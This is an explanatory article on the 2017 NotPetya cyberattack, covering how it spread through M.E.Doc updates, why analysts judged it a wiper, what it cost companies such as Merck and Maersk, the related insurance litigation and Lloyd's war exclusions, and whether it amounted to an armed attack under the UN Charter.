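# NotPetya and the threshold for treating a cyberattack as a cause for war

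## What was NotPetya, and what counts as a cause for war today?

NotPetya is malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. It destroyed data on the Windows computers it reached and soon spread abroad. Microsoft (2017) counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and then observed infections in another 64 countries, including Germany, Brazil, the United States and Russia. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion. At first the program looked like a new version of Petya, a family of ransomware from 2016 that encrypted victims' files so that criminals could sell back the key. The name NotPetya became common once analysts saw how much its code differed from Petya's.

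Lawyers and officials have since used the attack as a test case for how much harm one state must do to another before the victim may respond with military force. The traditional term for a provocation that justifies war is *casus belli*, Latin for "an occasion of war." Modern law uses narrower terms, and whether they fit NotPetya depends partly on what the malware did and who sent it.

### How the attack worked

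The attackers got in through a supplier, the Ukrainian firm Intellect Service. Ukrainian companies commonly filed their taxes with its accounting program, M.E.Doc. Cisco's security research group, Talos, estimated that 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used it, and foreign companies with operations in Ukraine ran it too. According to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp's case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, it was one of only two such programs that firms working with the government could use. M.E.Doc regularly checked a central server for updates, so anyone who controlled that server could run code on computers across most of the Ukrainian economy.

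Preparations took at least ten weeks. The Slovak security company ESET (2017) examined every M.E.Doc update from that year and found a backdoor, a concealed means of remote control, in three of them, issued on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The backdoor communicated only with M.E.Doc's own update server, so its traffic resembled an ordinary check for a new version. It collected email passwords and the EDRPOU number, an identifier that every organisation doing business in Ukraine must have, so the attackers could tell exactly whose computer they had entered. Eleven updates issued between the infected ones were clean, and ESET suspects that one of these surprised the attackers. They released different ransomware on 18 May, a day after a clean update had removed the backdoor from most machines, and it reached few victims.

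On the morning of 27 June an intruder logged into M.E.Doc's systems with an administrator's stolen password and set the update server to forward all requests to a machine the attackers controlled. Computers running M.E.Doc then received NotPetya through the backdoor and launched it. Cisco Talos, whose staff examined the server logs in Kyiv that week, dated the first rerouted request to 9:11 UTC and the last to 12:31, and saw no newly infected organisations outside that period. Afterwards the intruder restored the server's original settings, and somebody wiped the attackers' machine the same evening.

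From there the malware spread without further instructions. On each computer it extracted user names and passwords from memory, using code similar to Mimikatz, a freely available password-stealing tool. It then used them to log into neighbouring machines and start copies of itself through PsExec and WMIC, two legitimate tools that Windows administrators routinely use. On servers that manage a network, it also retrieved lists of the other machines attached to each segment. According to the US indictment, which Fry and Rebo (2020) condensed in *Summary* for the website Lawfare, the malware used two exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance, if the passwords did not work. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in this case in how Windows computers share files.

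Microsoft had released a patch for both flaws on 14 March, more than three months before the attack. The patch protected machines from the exploits, but NotPetya could still get into them with a valid password. One unpatched computer on which an administrator had logged in could therefore expose a network of patched ones, so failure to patch only partly explains why so many companies were infected.

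ESET traced the infections outside Ukraine to ordinary virtual private networks, the encrypted links through which M.E.Doc's users connected to business partners abroad. The malware could spread over such a link to a distant office as if that office were on the local network. WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that had used EternalBlue six weeks earlier, scanned the open internet for victims, but in a first-day analysis Cisco Talos (2017) found no such scanner in NotPetya. At Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, the first computer went down at 7:23 a.m. local time, a little over two hours after the first rerouted request in Kyiv.

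Analysts disagree on whether the attackers wanted to cause harm outside Ukraine. ESET (2018) called the damage to large corporations worldwide "most probably" unintended. Cisco Talos described the targets as Ukraine and the organisations that chose to do business with it, which would make foreign firms part of the aim. Demers, the US official who announced criminal charges in 2020, said in *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers* that the worldwide spread was "entirely foreseeable". The attack's design supports Demers, whether or not the attackers intended the spread. The backdoor let them identify their victims one by one, yet they built the malware to copy itself to any machine within reach, without checking who owned it or where it was.

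### Why analysts concluded that it was a wiper

NotPetya first encrypted files of several dozen common types, including documents, databases and backups. If it had sufficient privileges, it also replaced the master boot record, the code at the start of a disk that Windows needs to load, and scheduled a restart for between ten minutes and an hour later. After the restart, it displayed a fake message about a disk check and repair while it encrypted the index that records where every file on the disk is stored. It then displayed a ransom note that demanded $300 in bitcoin and gave a "personal installation key" for the victim to send with the payment.

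That key was useless. In working ransomware, such a string contains the decryption key in scrambled form, and only the criminals can unscramble it. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* traced how NotPetya produced the string on the screen and found that it was random data with no connection to the encryption. Even if a victim paid and sent in the key, the attackers could not have used it to recover the disk. Malware built to destroy data rather than hold it for ransom is called a wiper.

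The security researcher Matt Suiche independently reached the same conclusion in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* (2017), which compared the code with the Petya of 2016. The older program read each section of the disk before altering it, so that it could undo the change, while the new one overwrote eighteen sections without keeping a copy. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Suiche acknowledged, those sections hold nothing important on most computers. He also noted that a text file left on the disk contained a real key for the first level of encryption, which applied to individual files. In principle, somebody with the attackers' private key could have unlocked those files.

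A reader of Kaspersky's post raised another doubt, suggesting that the attackers might have kept a table matching each random string to its key. But they would have needed a way to receive the keys, and Cisco Talos found that the malware could not contact a server for remote unlocking. The attackers' only channel to their victims was one email address, which the provider, Posteo, promptly shut down.

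The attack's economics, like its code, suggest that it was not meant to make money. By using the M.E.Doc backdoor so conspicuously, the attackers gave up secret access to four-fifths of the businesses in Ukraine, and the bitcoin accounts named in the ransom note took in only about $10,000. A competent extortionist would not have given up that access for so little. Cisco Talos judged "with high confidence" that the purpose was destruction. It also judged, with moderate confidence, that the attackers were unlikely to have given up this access unless they had similar access elsewhere or could easily get it.

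Suiche thought the ransom note was a lure for the press, which was ready to blame criminals after WannaCry, and Demers called it a "false flag". Such a disguise matters to the question of war because a state can defend itself only against an attacker it has identified.

### Where EternalBlue came from

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, developed EternalBlue, the more famous of the two exploits, and used it for more than five years, according to former employees interviewed for a Washington Post story that the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. In its early days the tool crashed so many target computers that NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each use. One former employee compared the intelligence it brought in to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials wondered whether the flaw it exploited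 was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but they kept it secret.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen NSA hacking tools and offered them for auction. Once the agency learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which produced the March 2017 patch. On 14 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a large set of the tools for anyone to use (Roberts, 2017, *Hackers Warn of 'Microsoft Apocalypse' After Latest NSA Leaks*). WannaCry followed on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June.

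The former officials did not know how the group had obtained the tools. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp observe that the leak suited Russia's interest in portraying American cyber operations as a danger to everyone, which gives Russia a motive but does not prove it was behind the leak. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Brad Smith, the company's president, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison is a fair criticism of how the NSA guarded its tools, but the people who launched NotPetya are still responsible for it. They had also built in a second way of spreading that did not depend on the stolen tools.

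### Sandworm and the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict when NotPetya struck in June 2017. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and the fighting that followed in eastern Ukraine had killed more than 10,000 people. On the day of the attack, a car bomb in Kyiv killed a Ukrainian military intelligence colonel. The next day was Constitution Day, which marks the adoption of Ukraine's post-Soviet constitution.

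The group behind the attack, which security researchers call Sandworm, is Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) describes the unit's earlier attacks on Ukraine. On 23 December 2015 its officers entered the control systems of three electricity distributors and cut power to more than 225,000 customers. On 6 December 2016 they attacked the finance ministry and the state treasury while the government was preparing year-end pension payments, and blocked some 150,000 transactions. Eleven days later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour with Industroyer, malware built to operate a power grid's switches and circuit breakers.

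Technical evidence and the indictment both tie these operations to NotPetya. In April 2018 ESET caught the group trying to install a new backdoor whose code closely matched the one in Industroyer, and ESET had already traced NotPetya to the same group through the M.E.Doc backdoor. Code can be copied or planted to mislead, but ESET considered this and thought it unlikely. ESET generally does not name governments, but US prosecutors charged six officers of the unit and accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. These are charges, not convictions, as the US Department of Justice stressed in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. Still, accusations over cyberattacks rarely name individual officers and their unit, and several governments had already blamed the Russian military.

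Ukraine had already been in conflict with Russia for three years when NotPetya struck, so the question of whether the attack justified starting a war hardly arose there. Denmark, the United States, France and the other countries whose companies lost their networks were not fighting Russia, so for them it was a peacetime attack by another state's armed forces.

### From casus belli to the UN Charter

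Before the twentieth century, international law placed few limits on the decision to go to war. A government that wanted to fight announced its grievance, the casus belli, which could be almost anything, such as a broken treaty, an unpaid debt or an insult. France declared war on Prussia in 1870 after the publication of a telegram that made a diplomatic rebuff look like a humiliation. The term was more political than legal. It described the reason a state gave for war, and no court judged whether that reason was good enough.

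In August 1928 fifteen states signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, renouncing war as an instrument of national policy, and most other states joined later. But a government could evade the pact by fighting without admitting that it was at war, and Japan called its conquest of Manchuria in 1931 an "incident". In 1945 the drafters of the UN Charter closed this loophole by restricting the use of force, whether or not a state called it war. Under the Charter, a state may use force against another without that state's consent only in self-defence or when the UN Security Council authorises it. A casus belli can still explain why a government wants to fight, but it no longer gives that government a legal right to do so.

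Five terms carry most of the weight in what follows.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The drafters did not define *use of force*. Bombing and invasion plainly qualify, and so does some indirect help. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that arming and training rebels in another country can be a use of force.

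Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an *armed attack* occurs. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force and told states to consider an operation's "scale and effects". Troops crossing a border in strength would meet the test, but a minor frontier incident or merely supplying weapons to rebels would not. Most states accept that some unlawful uses of force are not armed attacks, but the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify a forcible defence. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court added that the Charter's rules apply whatever weapon a state uses. On that reasoning, malware can in principle amount to an armed attack.

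*Self-defence* is the use of force to stop or repel an armed attack. The force must be necessary and in proportion to that aim, and the state must report it to the Security Council at once. Force used only to punish is unlawful. Other states may join in if the victim asks. NATO's Article 5, which treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all, rests on this right of collective self-defence.

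A *countermeasure* is a normally unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop or repair the harm. The state might, for example, suspend a trade agreement with the wrongdoer, or break into a foreign government's server to shut down a hacking operation. A countermeasure may not involve force, it must be proportionate, and as a rule the injured state must first call on the other to stop. The target must also be responsible for the original wrong, so a state that takes a countermeasure against the wrong culprit acts unlawfully itself.

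*Retorsion* is an unfriendly but lawful response, such as expelling diplomats, cutting off voluntary aid or refusing visas. A state needs no legal justification for it and therefore no proof that anyone broke the law.

These terms are ordered by severity, and at each level a state can still use the responses available at lower levels. The table gives familiar examples that don't involve computers.

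| What the other state has done | Example | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Something hostile but lawful | Recalls its ambassador | Retorsion |
| Broken international law without using force | Stops honouring a trade treaty | Retorsion and countermeasures |
| Used force below the level of an armed attack | Arms a rebel group | Retorsion and countermeasures, but no force in the view of most states |
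| Carried out an armed attack | Invades or bombards | All of the above, and force in self-defence, alone or with allies |

The Security Council can authorise force if it finds a threat to international peace, even when there has been no armed attack. Russia, as a permanent member, could veto any such resolution against itself, so self-defence was the only legal basis for NotPetya's victims to respond with military force. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and the targeted state decides in the first instance whether one has occurred.

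No government said that NotPetya gave it cause for war. The attack caused billions of dollars in damage across dozens of countries, and in 2018 the United States, Britain and others publicly blamed the Russian military, one of whose units had carried it out. Legal scholars discussed whether NotPetya might have been a use of force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, but Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp found that no government invoked the article in its response. No state claimed that it had suffered an armed attack and could answer with force.

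## How much did NotPetya cost, who paid, and did the courts call it war?

An operation's scale and effects determine whether it counts as an armed attack, so it matters how much damage NotPetya did. The most reliable figures come from listed companies, which must tell investors about large losses. The most quoted figure, $10 billion, came from the US government, which has not published its calculation.

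### What the victims reported

Merck, the American drug company, reported the largest loss. The malware entered through a server in its Ukrainian office and infected about 10,000 machines within ninety seconds and 20,000 within five minutes. The final count exceeded 40,000, according to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), Merck's case against its insurers. In its *2017 Form 10-K* (2018), the annual report to the US securities regulator, Merck put its lost sales for 2017 at about $260 million and its extra costs at $285 million, after insurers had paid it $45 million. It expected to lose another $200 million in sales in 2018, but later reported an actual loss of $150 million.

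NotPetya stopped both the container line and the port business of Maersk, the Danish shipping group. *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*, from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, reports that loading systems were affected at 76 ports and puts the cost at 1.3 to 1.9 billion Danish kroner, or roughly $200–300 million. *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*, from the fruit and vegetable trade publication FreshPlaza, gives a narrower range of $250–300 million, taken from the company's accounts. Maersk's revenue still grew by 13 per cent that year, according to its *Annual Report 2017* (2018).

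FedEx's loss came through TNT Express, a European delivery company it had bought in 2016. FedEx put the cost at $300 million for the first quarter alone, and CIO Dive, a trade publication, later reported a total of $400 million. FedEx had told investors in July 2017 that it had no insurance covering the attack. Its employees bore part of the cost through reduced bonuses, and FedEx's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) lists restoring those bonuses among the uses of a corporate tax cut.

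Mondelēz, which makes Oreo biscuits and Cadbury chocolate, could not ship orders. Its finance chief told investors on the *MDLZ Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017) that the company had lost just over $100 million in revenue so far. FDBusiness reported in *Mondelēz International Delivers Margin Expansion* that the attack cut the year's growth by about 0.4 percentage points, or about $104 million on revenue of $25.9 billion. The company also recorded $84 million in extra expenses.

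The figures for Ukraine as a whole are less precise. *Responding to "the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History"* (2018), a commentary from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, says that NotPetya disabled 10 per cent of Ukraine's computers and cost 0.5 per cent of its GDP, but gives no method for either number.

| Victim | Reported loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (United States) | About $740 million | $410 million in lost sales over two years and $330 million in costs, before insurance |
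| FedEx, through TNT Express | About $400 million | Press estimate of the total |
| Maersk (Denmark) | $250–300 million | Company's estimate of its loss |
| Saint-Gobain (France) | About €250 million ($280 million) | Lost sales; the company put the loss of operating profit at about €80 million |
| Mondelēz (United States) | About $190 million | Lost sales and extra expenses |
| Reckitt Benckiser (United Kingdom) | About £100 million ($130 million) | Lost sales |
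| Ukraine | About $560 million | 0.5 per cent of 2017 GDP |

The company figures add up to about $2 billion, but the total mixes different kinds of loss. A lost sale deprives a company only of the profit, and sometimes the customer buys later. Mondelēz's third-quarter revenue, for example, included orders that the malware had delayed in the second. Estimates of Merck's loss also vary. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp put it at up to $670 million, but Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion from its insurers, nearly twice what its accounts show. An insurance claim may include items that the accounts do not list separately.

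### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

The White House gave no total when it blamed Russia on 15 February 2018. Its statement, quoted in The Cipher Brief, mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia, and the Americas". The larger number appeared that August in *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, Andy Greenberg's article for Wired. Greenberg attributed it to a White House assessment and said that Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, had confirmed it. Later accounts that credit the White House with the estimate are right about its source but add no independent evidence.

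In February 2018 ICDS put the worldwide cost at just "over $1 billion". That is close to the total of about $1.2 billion that the largest victims had disclosed by then, made up of Merck's losses for 2017, FedEx's for its first quarter, Maersk's loss and Mondelēz's lost revenue. A total based on such disclosures leaves out private companies, government offices, most of Ukraine's economy, and businesses that the malware never touched but that could not get their goods through a Maersk port or a TNT depot.

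Those indirect losses may account for most of the gap. In *Pirates without Borders* (2023), the economists Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva compared the customers of infected companies with similar firms and found that the customers lost about four times as much profit as the infected companies did. If the infected companies lost about $2 billion, a total near $10 billion is plausible. The $10 billion figure is best treated as a rough estimate that includes knock-on losses, since the direct losses in the table, including Ukraine's, total only about $2.6 billion.

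### The loss as a share of national income

Comparing these losses with GDP gives a sense of their size. The table uses the World Bank's figures for 2017.

| Economy | GDP | Loss counted | Share of GDP | Equivalent output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | $112 billion | $560 million | 0.5% | Nearly two days |
| Denmark | $332 billion | $300 million (Maersk) | 0.09% | About eight hours |
| United States | $19.6 trillion | $1.33 billion (Merck, FedEx, Mondelēz) | 0.007% | About 35 minutes |
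| World | $81 trillion | $10 billion | 0.012% | Just over an hour |

These shares show only orders of magnitude, because lost sales and repair bills are not the same as lost GDP. The Danish and American figures may be too high, because Maersk earns most of its money outside Denmark and many of TNT's operations were in Europe, or too low, because they omit smaller victims. The loss was large relative to the economy only in Ukraine. Even if the entire $10 billion had fallen on the United States, it would have come to 0.05 per cent of GDP.

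The losses were small even for some of the companies NotPetya hit. Merck told investors that cyberattacks, including this one, had not yet had a "material" effect on its finances, meaning one large enough to matter to a shareholder. FedEx's $400 million loss equalled about 8 per cent of its operating income that year.

### Injuries and hospitals

NotPetya is not known to have killed anyone. The New Jersey appeals court noted that the attack damaged property but found "no evidence" that it caused bodily injury or death, and Bossert told Wired that no one had died.

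When the US Department of Justice announced its charges in 2020, it said that Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group, had lost access to its cardiology, nuclear medicine, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and to its administrative computers for almost a month. In Ukraine, according to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, the malware interrupted banking, power, airport and metro services. Staff at the Chernobyl nuclear site had to measure radiation by hand.

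The attack also affected the supply of medicines. Merck shut down when demand for Gardasil 9, its vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancers, was higher than expected, so it borrowed doses from a stockpile that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention keeps for children. It replaced some of them in 2017 and the rest in 2018.

A delayed scan or operation could have harmed a patient without anyone tracing the harm to a computer failure. The court was also deciding an insurance dispute, so neither side had reason to search medical records in 64 countries. The absence of recorded injuries therefore does not prove that nobody was hurt.

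### Merck v. Ace

Merck had insured its property under twenty-six "all risks" policies, which cover any cause of loss they do not expressly exclude. Together the policies provided up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. They defined physical damage to include the corruption or destruction of data and software, so the insurers could not easily argue that nothing had been damaged. The insurers instead relied on an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or their agents.

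Merck reported its loss in July 2017, and the insurers reserved their right to refuse payment. They first invoked the war exclusion in March 2018, a month after the United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military. Merck sued on 2 August. Most of the insurers formally refused the claim on 20 August, citing a finding by the security consultancy Kroll, "with high confidence", that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely responsible.

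Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion in all, according to *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023), a commentary by the American law firm K&L Gates. Many insurers settled, and only eight remained by the time of the appeal. The sum still in dispute was $699,475,000, just under 40 per cent of the coverage.

The trial judge ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021. He wrote that no court had applied such an exclusion to anything remotely similar. Cyberattacks by states had become common, but insurers had kept almost the same wording for many years and had not changed it to warn customers. Merck was therefore entitled to assume that the exclusion covered only traditional warfare. *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023), a commentary by the London law firm DAC Beachcroft, called the judgment "sparsely reasoned".

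The appeals court upheld the result on 1 May 2023. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" meant any act of ill will by a government. The judges disagreed, holding that the exclusion required military action. They also held that courts must read exclusions narrowly and that the insurer bears the burden of proof.

The appeals court also reviewed a century of earlier cases and concluded that, for a war exclusion to apply, the loss must be clearly connected to war, or at least to a military action or objective. In 1970 a court applied an exclusion to a fire at a milk plant near Saigon because the flare that started it had been dropped in connection with military operations. In 1992 a New Jersey court applied one to injuries that American soldiers suffered from Agent Orange, a herbicide whose only foreseeable use was in the Vietnam War. But in 1974 a court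 refused to apply one to a Pan Am airliner that hijackers had blown up, and in 1922 another held that a collision between two merchant ships in a wartime convoy was an ordinary marine loss because faulty navigation had caused it.

The court's application of that rule to NotPetya is open to criticism. The judges placed the attack "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective", although Russia and Ukraine were fighting at the time and the exclusion expressly covered acts by military forces, which include the GRU. The court did not have to address this fully because the parties disputed who had carried out the attack and the trial judge had not settled the question. The judges argued more convincingly that the attackers had struck a civilian software company and its civilian customers. On that reasoning, an insurer might still win if malware had disabled an army's communications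 during an offensive. The court declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion would cover.

The insurers appealed again. In January 2024, shortly before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case, they settled with Merck on undisclosed terms, leaving the 2023 ruling in place.

### Mondelēz v. Zurich

Mondelēz sued its insurer, Zurich, in an Illinois court in October 2018. Mondelēz said the malware had permanently disabled 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, and it claimed more than $100 million under a property policy. Zurich had refused to pay, citing an exclusion closely resembling the one in Merck's policies. The companies settled in October 2022, before any verdict, and disclosed no details.

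The case therefore set no precedent, and nobody outside the settlement knows how the loss was divided. Forrester, in *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional*, reports settlements of $1.4 billion for Merck and $100 million for Mondelēz, but these figures match the amounts the companies claimed. Insurers bore an unknown share of both losses, while FedEx had no insurance to cover its own. Russia, which denies responsibility, has paid nothing.

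### How Lloyd's rewrote its exclusions

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups of investors, called syndicates, insure risks. In August 2022, after the trial ruling and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Lloyd's told the syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from specialist cyber policies. The requirement took effect on 31 March 2023, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

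The law firm note *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) summarises the minimum terms. A policy must exclude losses from war, declared or not, and from state-backed cyberattacks that "significantly impair" a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. It must also specify whether computers outside the affected state remain covered and how the parties will decide which state was responsible.

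Lloyd's warned in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) that a state may attack in order to disrupt another state, so its malware may be designed to cause failures across a whole system. Insurance works by spreading losses that rarely happen together, which fails when one attack hits thousands of customers in a morning.

According to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024), some syndicates thought the rule put them at a disadvantage against competitors outside Lloyd's. In May 2024 Lloyd's sorted the clauses in use into seven types. It decided to end Type 4, Type 6 (clauses that Lloyd's had temporarily exempted from the 2022 rule) and Type 7 (clauses that broke the rule, or no clause at all). The table describes the first five types.

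| Type | What the insurer does not cover | New policies from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any state-backed cyberattack | Permitted |
| 2 | State-backed attacks that are part of a war, and all losses from other state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state | Permitted |
| 3 | As Type 2, except that losses outside the impaired state remain covered if the attack was not part of a war | Permitted |
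| 4 | As Type 3, except that losses from wartime attacks also remain covered outside the warring states | Not permitted |
| 5 | As Type 2 or 3, but impairment depends on a state's forcible response and broad damage to infrastructure | Permitted |

The outcome for a company in Merck's position would now depend heavily on which clause it had bought. Type 1 would exclude the whole loss. Type 3 would leave most of it covered, because most of Merck's computers were outside Ukraine, but only if NotPetya was not part of a war. An insurer could argue that it was, because Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014. Type 4 would have protected a bystander against that argument, but syndicates may now offer such protection only as a separate and explicit product.

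Merck's policies covered property, so these rules would not have applied to them directly. Lloyd's has separately required syndicates in every class of business to make clear whether their policies cover cyber losses. According to Simmons & Simmons, many cyber policies outside Lloyd's still use exclusions identical or close to wording from before the Second World War.

The insurer still has to prove that an exclusion applies. According to Lockton's broker's guide, *Cyber and technology exposure*, the common London clauses require the insurer to show either that the attack was part of a war, or that a state was behind the attack and that it had a "major detrimental impact" on a state's functioning. The insurer may use a formal accusation by the government of the country where the affected computers are as evidence of who was responsible, according to Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance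 Market for Cyber Incidents*. A government that publicly blames another state for an attack could therefore help insurers refuse claims from its own companies.

As of March 2026, these clauses were largely untested. Simmons & Simmons asked how long an impairment must last, and whether an exclusion would still apply if a state quickly restored its security. The firm also thought an English court might decide a case like Merck's differently. That month Araullo (2026), in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries*, reported that Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems at Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. The group demanded no ransom. Its links to Iran might help an insurer show state backing, but the insurer would find it much harder to argue that the loss of one manufacturer's computers significantly impaired the United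 States.

### Why the contract ruling does not settle the matter for states

The New Jersey judges interpreted a phrase in an insurance policy under rules that favour the customer, including one that resolves any real ambiguity against the insurer. International law gives no such advantage to a state that says it was attacked. If the state uses force in self-defence, it must show that an armed attack occurred.

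In 1953, a New Jersey court had to decide whether a soldier killed in Korea had died in a war, although Congress had never declared one. It held that "war" in a private contract should have its ordinary meaning, whatever its technical or political meaning elsewhere. The UN Charter's test for when a state may use force does not depend on the word "war".

In the Merck case, the international lawyers Chimène Keitner, Rebecca Crootof, David Sloss and Mary Ellen O'Connell argued in a joint brief that "war" and "hostilities" mean armed force between rival states, and that the US government had been careful not to extend them to malicious cyber activity. The appeals court noted this argument but based its decision on the policy's wording and earlier insurance cases. Politicians used these terms more loosely. Meyer (2018), in *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*, quoted the British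 government as saying that the world had "entered a new era of warfare", but Britain claimed no right to use force.

Merck's victory therefore does not stop a government from treating a cyberattack as an armed attack, nor would a loss have given the United States a right to strike Russia. State responses to cyberattacks now affect insurance more clearly than insurance rulings affect the right to use force. Under a Type 5 clause, an insurer's liability can depend on whether a state responded to the cyberattack with force, which no state did after NotPetya.

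## Did NotPetya meet the legal test for armed self-defence?

NotPetya probably did not meet the test. Most governments read the UN Charter as allowing a state to respond with force only if it has suffered an armed attack. NotPetya broke no machinery and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. The best counterargument is that a computer that has lost its data and will not start is damaged, in which case the Russian military did a great deal of damage in one day. Even then, a victim would have struggled to justify force, because the attack was over before force could have stopped it.

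### The Nicaragua judgment

In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan waters. It called this collective self-defence, arguing that Nicaragua was sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador and that the United States was coming to El Salvador's aid. So the International Court of Justice had to decide whether supplying another country's rebels was an armed attack, and in 1986 it held that it was not.

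The judges reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, then considered how a state could commit one without using its regular army. They held that when a state sends armed bands across a border, the operation is an armed attack if its "scale and effects" would have made it one, rather than a mere frontier incident, had regular troops carried it out. They did not specify how many deaths or how much property damage would make an operation an armed attack.

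They also limited who may respond. The victim must itself declare that it has suffered an armed attack, and other states may use force on its behalf only if it asks them to. If the wrong falls short of an armed attack, other states may not respond with force.

### From armed bands to malware

After a wave of cyberattacks, mostly from Russian territory, struck Estonia in 2007, lawyers began to ask how the test applied to such attacks. Two years later the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institute in Tallinn, brought together a group of international lawyers to study the question. They published the *Tallinn Manual* in 2013 and a broader second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in February 2017, four months before NotPetya.

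The Manual is not a treaty and binds nobody. But in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) survey what governments have said about the law on resorting to force and find that states tend to rely on the Manual when they write their own positions. Michael Schmitt edited both editions of the Manual, so he has an interest in that finding, but the survey quotes the states at length.

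Under Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be one. Rule 71 also uses scale and effects as the test for an armed attack. In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice considered whether the actions of irregular forces would have been an armed attack if regular troops had carried them out. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies similar reasoning to malware by comparing its effects with those of bombs or sabotage.

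On this test, an operation that kills or injures people, or destroys objects, is a use of force unless the harm is trivial. For less clear cases, the experts listed eight factors that governments would probably weigh. These are predictions about how states will judge an operation, not legal criteria. Only severity can settle the question alone. The list is open-ended, so a government might also consider the attacker's record or the kind of target. The experts offered the list for uses of force and did not say whether it worked for armed attacks, but Norway, the United States and NATO have since applied similar lists to both.

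### The eight factors applied to NotPetya

| Factor | Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm did it do? | Doubtful as force, weak as an armed attack | No known deaths, injuries or broken machinery, but tens of thousands of disabled computers and interruptions to banks, power companies and hospitals |
| Immediacy | How soon did the harm follow? | Towards force | The malware infected 20,000 of Merck's machines in five minutes, which left no time for diplomacy |
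| Directness | How short was the chain from act to harm? | Towards force for the data, against it for most of the money | The malware itself destroyed the data, but lost sales also depended on customers, markets and each firm's backups |
| Invasiveness | How far did it intrude into protected systems? | Mixed | The attackers abused a trusted supplier and reached government networks, but most victims ran ordinary office systems |
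| Measurability | Can the victim count the effects? | Towards force | Companies counted their lost machines and published their losses, though the estimate for Ukraine has no stated method |
| Military character | Did armed forces carry it out or suffer it? | Mixed | A military intelligence unit carried it out during a war, but against mainly civilian targets |
| State involvement | How close was the state to the act? | Strongly towards force | US prosecutors say that serving GRU officers wrote parts of the malware |
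| Presumptive legality | Does international law normally permit this kind of act? | Slightly towards force | Destroying foreign data goes beyond spying, propaganda or economic pressure, which the law does not forbid as such, but no settled practice treats it as force |

Half of the verdicts lean towards a use of force, but they do not carry equal weight. State involvement is close to a precondition, since Article 2(4) of the UN Charter binds only states, and neither speed nor military authorship makes a small harm more serious. Severity matters most, and it is where the case for calling NotPetya a use of force is weakest. A government could reasonably have called it one, but an armed attack has to be graver still.

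The case of Stuxnet shows how much graver an armed attack must be than a use of force. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, physically wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. The Manual's experts classed it as a use of force but could not agree on whether it was an armed attack. NotPetya reached far more machines in far more places, but it did not physically wreck them.

The directness of the harm matters mainly for the $10 billion estimate, much of which probably consists of knock-on losses. Economic sanctions also do their harm indirectly, and states rejected a proposal to treat economic pressure as force when they drafted the UN Charter in 1945. They rejected the idea again in 1970. France has since declared that economic damage alone can sometimes amount to an armed attack, but no other government has said so as plainly.

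### Is a wiped computer a damaged one?

Merck's 40,000 infected computers show the difficulty. The hardware was undamaged, but any data without a copy elsewhere was lost. A technician could make each computer work again by erasing its disk and reinstalling Windows.

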